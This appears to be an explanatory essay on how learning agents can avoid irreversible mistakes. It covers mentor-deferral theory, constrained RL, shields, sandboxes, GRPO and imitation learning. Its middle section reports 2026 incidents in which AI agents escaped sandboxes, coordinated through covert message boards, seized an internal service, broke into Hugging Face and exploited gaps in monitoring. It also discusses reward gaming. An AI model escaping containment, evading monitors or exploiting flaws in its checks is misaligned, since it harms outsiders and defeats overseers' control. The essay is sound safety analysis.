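Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that can defer to a mentor, which is a person or trusted system. It hands over control when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise does what it thinks best. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor could from the same position, and that its rate of deferring falls to zero. They tested a simplified version on a ten-by-ten grid, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap with a large, permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred on about 7% of its steps and earned more on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The test was small, and its mentor knew every danger. Mentee's overall safety is also not guaranteed,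 because it can still walk into a trap when it follows its own judgement.

An agent that can ask for help may still cause a catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can question a mentor and whose chance of survival is the product of its chances in each round. They want the number of questions to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. Their first theorem is that, in general, any agent that asks this rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

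An example with a million rounds illustrates this. In each round, the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses between two actions. The range consists of 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of the actions is safe, but which one varies without any pattern from section to section. The unsafe action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000. Its average risk across a section is 1 in 40,000.

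If the agent asks only 100 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,900 sections, and it takes the unsafe action in about 495,000 rounds. Each unsafe action carries a tiny risk, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about four in a million. A few more questions wouldn't solve the problem in general, because the worst case can always have many more sections than the agent has questions.

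The agent can avoid this if the mentor's policy follows a pattern that a learner could pick up with few mistakes. One sufficient condition is that the set of possible policies has a finite Littlestone dimension, as the robot's list of flask sizes does. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the agent's extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and the rate at which it asks for help then both go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

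However, an agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless. In a 2025 paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues therefore also require high reward, in environments where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. The agent's only feedback comes from asking the mentor, who shows what they would do. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same situation and then act separately. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, regret includes all the reward the agent loses as a result.

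The paper also assumes "local generalisation", which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar situation as whatever the mentor would choose there. The difference is at most L times the distance between the two situations.

The proof consists of three reductions, each turning a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one. To illustrate them, we can assume a million rounds, L = 1, and situations described by a single number between 0 and 1. We can also assume that the mentor's policy is so simple that a learner told the right action after every round would make at most one mistake.

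The first reduction covers a learner that is told the right answer only when it asks. It asks at random in about 32,000 of the million rounds, or roughly one in 32. It can repeat its one mistake until it asks in a round that exposes the mistake, so the expected number of mistakes rises from one to at most about 32.

The second reduction limits the damage from each of those mistakes. Before acting, the agent checks whether it has already seen the mentor take the same action in a situation less than 0.001 away. If it hasn't, it asks and copies the mentor. Any remaining mistake is therefore close to a case where the mentor did the same thing, and it adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe. Thirty-two such mistakes add at most about 3%. The check requires extra questions, but far fewer than the agent asks at random.

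The third reduction shows that the unchanged algorithm also earns high reward. The agent never sees its rewards, so it behaves the same way however catastrophe is defined, and the 3% limit holds for every definition that satisfies local generalisation. "Catastrophe" can therefore mean drifting into situations the mentor would have avoided. The chance of such a drift is at most about 3%, and it can reduce the reward by at most 1 point in each of the million rounds, so the agent's expected regret is at most about 32,000 points, or 3% of the maximum.

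In general, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), apart from constants and a logarithm in the regret bound, where n is the number of numbers needed to describe a situation. The table shows how the bound on questions weakens as n grows, ignoring constants.

| Numbers per situation (n) | Exponent | Share of the first million rounds spent asking | Rounds until the share falls to 1% |
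|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10^44 |

At one round per second, 10^24 rounds would take far longer than the age of the universe, and five numbers are barely enough to describe even a simple object like a teacup. The bound gets worse as the number of dimensions grows because the agent needs a mentor's example near every situation it might meet. At intervals of a tenth, ten examples can cover a line, a hundred can cover a square, and ten billion can cover a ten-dimensional cube.

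These figures are upper bounds, so a real agent might need much less help. The exponent isn't specific to irreversible errors. The authors note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same one in 2012 for a similar problem in which the agent could recover from every error. The authors say their own algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

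### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses a danger that Mentee did not remove, which is that an agent might cause a disaster while following its own judgement. Real rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes it could also receive −L, a very large loss. After a long run of ordinary rewards, it has little left to gain from trying anything new and much to lose.

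The agent continually estimates the average of its future rewards, with more weight on the near future. If the estimate falls to −1 or lower, a mentor takes over until it recovers. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that it will receive a reward of −L in every round from now on. Its estimate is then at most 1 − q(L + 1). With L = 999, a probability of 1 in 500 is enough to bring in the mentor.

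New events raise that probability. The agent gives some weight to every world that a program could simulate, and more weight to worlds with shorter programs. In some of these worlds, everything has gone as the agent remembers, but the first time it pours tea over a customer, the reward drops to −L forever. If the agent has never poured tea over anyone, nothing in its experience counts against such a world. The possibility of such a world discourages the agent from trying new things, whereas in the proof about the fuse box, the possibility of a heaven forced it to try everything.

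Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes an event of a given kind before a mentor has caused one. The L required depends on the length of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and it doubles with every extra bit. An event whose program is 20 bits longer needs an L about a million times larger. The guarantee is therefore strongest for dangers that are simple to describe.

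The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, to learn from good strategies it might have missed. It starts these periods less and less often, with a probability of 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. At some steps, the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor would. Over T steps, the number of these grows roughly like T to the power 2/3, however many numbers it takes to describe a situation.

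That exponent looks much better than those in the table, but it measures something different. Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent with what a mentor could achieve from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap isn't penalised for having fallen in, whereas Plaut and colleagues' regret includes that loss. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore need their safety theorem to show that the agent avoids the trap.

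The handcuffs also block harmless novelty, so they might stop the robot from trying a better way to pour than any mentor has ever used. More seriously, no computer can run the agent exactly as defined, because it would have to consider every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

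### When the safeguards fail

An agent that matches its mentor is only as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each day, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 days without one, and an agent that did equally well would satisfy the theorems. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that it may be better not to use AI for a task if no mentor is almost always safe.

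A competent mentor can also take over too late. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the results of others' actions. A waiter who has never spilled anything might spill if the robot hands over a full pot that is already tipping. In the models, the mentor always responds before the agent acts. But a real supervisor may be asleep or watching many other robots, so the agent needs something safe to do while it waits.

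The safeguards also depend on the agent recognising an unfamiliar situation. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 millimetres across and the other 3.1. They look almost identical, but if the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 millimetres, an agent that judges similarity by size alone will treat the second spot as familiar and never ask about it. The frothy tea in the flask overflowed for much the same reason. If the measure of similarity is too strict, the agent asks about situations it could have handled.

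The proof in the 2025 paper requires the agent to measure these distances perfectly. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which it calls a major open problem. The proof also requires local generalisation. Without it, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's policy is fairly simple.

Liaw and Plaut's agent doesn't need a mentor, but it needs a way of doing nothing that is always safe. A robot that hasn't started to pour tea can put the pot down, but if it freezes halfway through, the tea keeps flowing. A surgical robot can't safely stop in the middle of an operation either. When both stopping and continuing could be disastrous, and the agent has no experience of either, it faces the Heaven or Hell problem again.

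A system that can't afford to learn from irreversible mistakes needs information from somewhere else. Some methods start with a policy known to be safe by some margin and use part of that margin to experiment. Near misses could be another source. Plaut and his co-authors remark that people who survive severe food poisoning may be more careful about what they eat afterwards, but the agent in their model can't learn this way because its only feedback is the mentor's answers.

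## Can the mistakes be kept where they do no harm?

Builders who can't tell in advance which mistakes are irreversible can try to arrange the learning so that no mistake affects anyone. Besides asking a mentor, the tea robot could practise in a computer simulation, study records of a waiter's work, or practise in the tearoom with a person or device ready to stop its arm. Each method avoids real spills by relying on an assumption about the tearoom that a real spill would have tested.

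### Practice that spills nothing

In a simulation, a program calculates what each tilt of the pot would do, so the robot can practice a million pours without spilling real tea. What it learns is right only if the calculation matches the tearoom, and small discrepancies add up. Suppose that a pour takes 100 steps, and that at each step the simulator has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing from the real pot. The real pour then has at least a 0.999^100, or about 90%, chance of following the simulated course. In up to about one pour in ten, the robot ends up in a situation it didn't encounter in practice.

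In that calculation, the simulator's errors are accidents, but reinforcement learning can teach a robot to exploit them. If simulated tea never splashes, the robot may discover that it can serve fastest by pouring from a metre above the cup, and training will then reinforce a technique that depends on the simulator's error. Engineers call the difference between the simulator and the real world the simulation-to-reality gap. A common remedy is to vary the simulator at random, with thicker tea, stiffer joints and heavier pots, so that the robot must find a technique that works in every version. This covers only what the engineers thought to vary, so if they didn't think of frothy tea, the robot will first encounter it while serving a customer.

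Developers can also train a policy entirely from records of what others did, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. If the robot gets records of 10,000 pours by a waiter who tilted the pot steeply 1% of the time, only 100 of them are relevant to a policy that always tilts steeply. If each pour involves three separate decisions, and the waiter made the unusual choice 1% of the time at each, only one pour in a million would match a policy that always makes the unusual choice, so the records probably contain none.

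The robot's formula will still produce an estimate for such a pour. When a learner picks the highest of many poorly supported estimates, it tends to pick an overestimate. The usual remedy is to lower the estimates for actions that are rare in the records, which keeps the robot close to the waiter's habits.

### Limits, shields and a hand on the switch

A robot that practises among real cups needs some other protection. One approach gives it two scores, a reward for good service and a cost for harm, and looks for the policy with

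the highest expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where d is the amount of harm the designers accept. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the action.) A common way to solve it is to train the robot on reward − λ × cost, where λ is a price for harm. The training procedure raises λ when the measured cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below. The robot therefore has to exceed the limit before the price goes up, so the limit may hold for the finished policy without holding during training.

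The limit also applies to an average. Suppose a spill counts as 1 point, a scald counts as 100, and the limit is an average of 1 point a day. A robot that spills one cup every day meets the limit, and so does one that pours perfectly for 99 days and scalds somebody on the hundredth. Designers can set a separate limit of zero for scalds, but then they need a way to know which untried actions carry no risk of scalding.

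A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that could lead to harm. It has to act before anything has gone wrong. For example, a robot that carries tea at 1 metre per second, and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, needs 25 centimetres to stop, so the shield must start braking at least 25 centimetres from a toddler. If the designers' model of the brakes is correct and the robot always has a safe alternative, the shield prevents every collision, even when the robot chooses its actions at random. But if a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs 50 centimetres, and a shield designed for dry floors will act too late.

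When nobody can write the rule down, a person can do the shield's job. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on Atari games in *Trial without Error*. A person watched a learning agent play for about four hours and blocked any action about to cause a "catastrophe", which the researchers defined for each game. In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. A second program learned from the person's decisions and did the blocking for the rest of the training. When the catastrophes were simple, the scheme prevented all of them without harming the agent's learning. An agent that only lost points for each catastrophe kept causing them, because it forgot the penalty after avoiding them for a while.

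The scheme failed in Road Runner, where a bird flees a coyote. The catastrophe to be prevented was dying on the first level, which could raise the agent's score by letting it collect that easy level's points again. The blocking program reduced deaths from about 5 per 1,000 frames to about 1 per 10,000, but the agent kept finding situations that the program misclassified. Saunders and his co-authors also estimated that harder environments would need an infeasible amount of human labour.

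More recent methods try to do without the watcher. In *ActSafe* (2025), Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues describe an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and estimates how uncertain that model is. The agent is optimistic about reward, so it explores what it doesn't know, and pessimistic about safety, so it only follows plans that would be safe even if the model were wrong by a plausible margin. They prove that the agent stays safe while it learns and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The proof requires reliable estimates of uncertainty, well-behaved surroundings and some policies known to be safe from the start. Their experiments used simulated tasks, some of which gave the agent only camera images.

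Such guarantees suit a robot arm because its engineers can list the dangers and measure how near the arm is to each one. The dangers of a language model with a web browser are much harder to list.

### How the walls failed in 2026

Companies that train large language models have relied heavily on sandboxes, isolated computing environments in which a system's actions should affect nothing outside. They need sandboxes because their models increasingly work as agents that write and run programs and browse the web. In 2026, agents got out of their sandboxes more than once.

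A technical report by OpenAI gives the most detailed account of the first major escape. In July, OpenAI was testing how well two models, one of them a research prototype it never intended to release, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their most capable. The agents got past the controls that separated them from the internet and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material relevant to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems, and they downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI describes this as an unintended byproduct of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

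Companies test unfinished products all the time, usually at little risk to outsiders. In *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the escapes were more like a new aeroplane falling on people who weren't even passengers.

The July agents were taking a test, so the break-in can't be excused as a mistake they had to make to learn. But the trouble had started in training. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which required files the agent couldn't reach. The agent looked for a way around the block and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, partly by using messages that agents left for one another in an internal service meant for something else, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity.

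On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy use knocked out the internal service, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again by a different route. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

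The research prototype had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. After OpenAI shut down the first message board, agents running that model built another. Training may have taught them to do so, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior comes before a high score, which can include using a hole in the sandbox that helps with a task. The timing doesn't prove it, though. The agent in Road Runner could also gain from its blocker's mistakes. In both cases, the builders relied on a barrier that the learner might earn more reward by getting around.

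### Two pauses

OpenAI responded by halting research jobs in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, then cleared the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When that was published on 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI acted partly because of what happened in July and partly because it had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its risk framework.

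During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of events. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

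The second escape happened during a training run, when a model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI's statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), dates the incident to 20 September, as do most other accounts, but IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) gives 2 September. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October.

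In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents were on the internet. Its new monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But containment failed again, in an environment that OpenAI had already tightened in response to the July incident.

### A web made of stored pages

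OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. The models practise searching, browsing and using applications in what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large collection of stored web pages. Engadget reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the agents keep their browsers and programming tools but can communicate only with other authorised agents. The New Indian Express adds in *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* that OpenAI supplements the stored pages with simulated internet environments.

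OpenAI's statement says the model that escaped in September found a way out of "this offline world", so at least some version of the offline world was already in use, though some press accounts present it as OpenAI's response to the escape. The pause was meant to make the offline world harder to escape.

An offline world combines stored web pages with simulated replies in a setting where a model's mistakes do no outside harm. The stored pages show only what somebody saved, so when the model fills in a form or places an order, a program has to make up the reply. Research on such programs is at an early stage. The Decoder's *Web world models could give AI agents consistent environments to explore* describes a system by Feng and colleagues in which ordinary code fixes the rules and a language model writes the descriptions. The code stops a player from walking through a locked door or spending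 money they don't have, whatever the language model writes. The examples are travel guides and games, whose rules the programmers choose, but on the real web an agent meets rules that other people wrote and that nobody has collected in one place.

OpenAI tested the new restrictions by having teams of its own agents try to break through them. The test used hundreds of billions of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost every connection that gave limited internet access, Business Standard reports in *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found ways to escape from virtual machines, which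 should separate an agent from the computer it runs on, and to pass messages between isolated tasks. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws or tightened the restrictions around them, and reported its findings to the makers of the software.

OpenAI concluded that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit "while concealing their activity from our monitors". This leaves open the possibility of other routes, and it depends on how well the monitors work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes,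 as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has disclosed incidents of its own, recently disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, while OpenAI's rule covers training and most of its evaluations.

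Neither company has cut every outside connection. OpenAI says that complete isolation isn't feasible yet, because some monitoring and testing needs such connections. Adler has pointed out that a company that physically separated its data centres from the internet would have to station research teams at sites around the world. In remarks repeated in Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, he doubted that the extra security would justify the expense.

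### From the laboratory to the public

A sandbox can protect people from a model only while the model stays in it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company's safeguards change as a model moves towards release. During research, OpenAI mainly contains the model. Once employees start using it, OpenAI relies more on close monitoring and on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. After release, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse by customers.

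Internal use is an awkward stage for containing mistakes because the model gains access to valuable systems before its public release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that employees can let the model reach more of the internet, their Slack messages, and the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI says the July incident showed that it can't rely on a sandbox alone to restrain a capable model.

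OpenAI has also built a central stop system called Control Room. Before a model produces output for a research job, the software that runs it must get permission from Control Room. If someone stops the job, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects all requests until the system recovers, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. This rule already applied to research on the most capable models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest.

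Refusing by default makes sense for a research job, which can usually stop at any point without hurting anyone, unlike a robot halfway through a pour. But a person or the monitoring system still has to give the order to stop. The events of May to July unfolded over weeks, so a delay of 35 seconds would have made no difference. On 27 June, staff had seen enough to stop the test but decided to let it run.

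### Making the case for carrying on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since adopted them in other fields, including the car industry and healthcare.

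For the tea robot, the main claim might be that it can serve hot tea to seated adults with an acceptably low risk of scalding. Its builder would list the ways it could scald somebody, explain how the design deals with each, and support each explanation with evidence, such as ten thousand test pours without a scald. The builder would also have to argue that the test pours resembled those in the tearoom, which would reveal the flaw in using a simulator where tea never splashes.

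OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each generation of models brings new abilities, which make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

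The documents would cover three layers of protection: training that doesn't reward bad behaviour, containment, and live monitoring. The first includes finding and repairing faulty tasks like the impossible spreadsheet. The journalist 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

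Under those rules, an unanswered alert in June would have stopped the run. An alert that staff answered wrongly might not have.

The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. By November, however, OpenAI required an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent.

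Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In established practice, engineers start the case when they start the design and revise it until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases have mostly concerned the decision to release a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument for its safety.

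They also find faults in the arguments themselves. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. Another proposal would turn safety cases into fixed standards, although their purpose is to let developers argue from the particular system and its setting. Engineers call the danger "paper safety", in which people write the document to approve a decision they have already made.

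Feakins and colleagues were criticizing earlier papers, and OpenAI's guidelines avoid part of the criticism because they apply before and during training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, since decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. A case that covers only reinforcement learning has this weakness. A model might pass every test offline because it never encountered a live website, and the team responsible for internal use would need to know that before giving it a browser.

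The dissenting report and the vetoes offer some protection against safety that exists only on paper, though the people who hold the vetoes work for the company that wants the model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, and that one of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. California sued OpenAI the week the article appeared, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

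### The price of containment

OpenAI said in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two pauses lasted about three and a half weeks in total, and some projects waited longer. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The teams of agents that attack the security barriers use additional computing, and OpenAI has reserved capacity for them to continue. It also expects safety cases to slow its releases.

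The company that takes these precautions bears the burden of them. OpenAI has complained that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, though it said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Without the precautions, part of the harm falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which have no say in how the developer tests its models. A delay of three and a half weeks seems modest by comparison, though OpenAI expects future models to test the resulting safeguards again.

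A less visible drawback is that the models learn where their actions affect no one. A stored copy of an online shop never runs out of stock, and nobody complains when an agent places the same order 50 times. A model can learn to use such a shop efficiently without learning to avoid what would annoy or harm a real shopkeeper. Its developer then uses it internally on real websites, gives it access to the company's own systems, and relies more on its alignment than on technical barriers to prevent harm.

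OpenAI plans to keep training offline until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said what standard they would have to meet. Offline tests can show that a model stays within the offline environment and behaves well towards stored web pages, but somebody eventually has to let it use a live website to find out how it behaves there.

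## Do mistakes make training work better?

Mistakes do little harm in a good sandbox, but they are worth having only if they improve the finished system. In one popular way of training language models they clearly do, because the model learns from its successes only by comparing them with failures.

### Eight answers to one question

Many developers now train language models with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0), and training compares each mark with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. It then makes the right answers more likely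 and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and every difference is zero. The rewards then don't change the model, even though it may have written thousands of words per answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that this holds "even if every response is unsafe". If a model gives eight dangerous answers to a dangerous request, the reward does nothing to discourage them.

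*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of a question's push depends on the standard deviation of the group's marks. In some versions of GRPO, which skip the division, the push depends instead on the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. For a pass-or-fail mark with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). The table also gives the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers, which is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

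| Success rate | Variance of the mark | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 34% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 8% |

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. At a 99% success rate, about twelve groups in every thirteen contain only successes and are wasted. The table is symmetrical, so the same fraction is wasted at a 1% success rate, where those groups contain only failures.

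Developers therefore try to choose questions that the model gets right some of the time. Yu and colleagues discard the unanimous groups and draw new questions, but this wastes the answers the model has already written. *ThinkPrior* (2026) tries to avoid that waste by predicting each question's difficulty before the model attempts it and favouring questions with a middling predicted success rate. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) deals with questions the model almost never gets right by giving it the beginning of a correct solution to finish. A longer beginning nearly always raises the success rate. With this help, the model could learn from a substantial share of these questions.

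*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that training checkpoints performed worse when the model got more questions wrong on every attempt, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weaker evidence than it looks that such failures slow learning, because a worse model will have more of them either way.

A group with both right and wrong answers can also mislead training. When only one answer in eight is right, GRPO gives that answer a weight of about 2.6, even if the model reached it by luck. This weight follows from a formula in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026).

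### The sixteen per cent rule

Another well-known calculation puts the best failure rate for learning well below 50%. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) asked how difficult examples should be for a learner to improve fastest when it chooses between two answers and is then told which was right.

Suppose that the tea robot looks at two cups and says which is larger. The true difference is Δ millilitres, but the robot's estimate is off by a random amount with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and a standard deviation of σ. It picks the wrong cup whenever the random error outweighs the true difference. If F is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve, the error rate is

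F(−Δ/σ) = F(−βΔ), where β = 1/σ

β is the robot's precision, and learning means raising it. Wilson and his co-authors assume that the robot learns by gradient descent, which changes its adjustable numbers more when the error rate is more sensitive to them. So the robot learns fastest on the cups for which a small gain in precision would prevent the most errors. The error rate's sensitivity to precision is Δ × f(βΔ), where f is the height of the bell curve. It is greatest when βΔ = 1, which means the difference between the cups equals the robot's typical error. The error rate is then F(−1), or 15.87%.

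If the robot is typically off by 10 millilitres, it should practise on cups that differ by 10, which it would get wrong 16% of the time. With cups that differ by 30, it would be wrong about once in 700 tries and would learn about 18 times more slowly. With cups that differ by 1, it would be wrong 46% of the time and learn about six times more slowly, because its answers would be nearly random whatever it did. As the robot improves, the difference between the cups should shrink so that it is still wrong 16% of the time. Once its typical error falls to 5 millilitres, for example, the cups should differ by 5.

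In this model, the robot's precision grows much faster if the teacher changes the cups as the robot improves. If the teacher holds the error rate fixed this way, precision grows like the square root of the number of examples, so doubling precision takes about four times as many examples. If the teacher keeps using the same cups, precision eventually grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of examples.

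Wilson and colleagues tested the rule on a perceptron, a simple neural network that changes only when it is wrong. In simulations with error rates from 1% to 50%, it learned fastest near 16%, even though higher error rates would have made it change more often. They also trained a slightly larger network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, or into high and low, at error rates from 5% to 30%. It did best on new digits when its error rate in training had been about 15%.

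The best error rate depends on the assumptions. It rises to 18% or even 25% if the robot's errors follow a distribution with more extreme values. Wilson and his co-authors left open what happens with more than two possible answers, or when the learner adjusts itself after a whole batch of examples. For a learner that remembers every example perfectly and weighs them all by the laws of probability, the order of a given set of examples makes no difference, and there is no best difficulty to follow as it improves.

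A 50% error rate also means something different in GRPO. Anyone can get half of a series of two-way choices right by guessing, so a learner with that error rate can't tell the two options apart. Guessing rarely solves a hard mathematics problem, so a model that solves one half the time already has most of the skill it needs, and its failures are informative.

In both cases, the builder makes the problems harder, and the learner errs because of the difficulty, not because it was made to err. A robot that deliberately picked the wrong cup in 16% of easy cases would gain nothing.

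### The trouble with a perfect teacher

Mistakes also matter when a system learns by copying. If the tea robot copies a waiter who never makes mistakes, its training won't include examples of what to do after one.

Suppose the waiter serves black tea and green tea at alternate places along a table, following a card at each place with the guest's order. Because he never makes a mistake, the previous cup predicts the next one as well as the card does, so his demonstrations don't show which he is following. The robot happens to learn the rule "pour the kind you didn't pour last time", and slips once in a thousand cups.

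Judged on the waiter's own tables, the robot would get an average of 0.1 cups wrong out of 100. But when it serves alone, the previous cup is its own. After one slip it is out of step with the cards, and every later cup is wrong until a second slip puts it right. For T cups and a slip rate of ε, the expected number of wrong cups is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε)

This gives an average of 4.7 wrong cups out of 100, and 284 out of 1,000. About nine in ten tables of 100 guests have no wrong cups, but at the remaining one, roughly half the guests get the wrong tea.

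The formula comes from an example by Kääriäinen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the example to show how badly copying an expert can go. If a learner differs from the expert in a share ε of the situations the expert meets, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, the learner's total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. A task ten times longer can therefore lead to a hundred times as much extra penalty, because a slip takes the learner into situations the expert never met.

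Their remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels every situation the learner got into with the action he would have taken there.
4. The learner trains again on all the records so far, and the cycle repeats.

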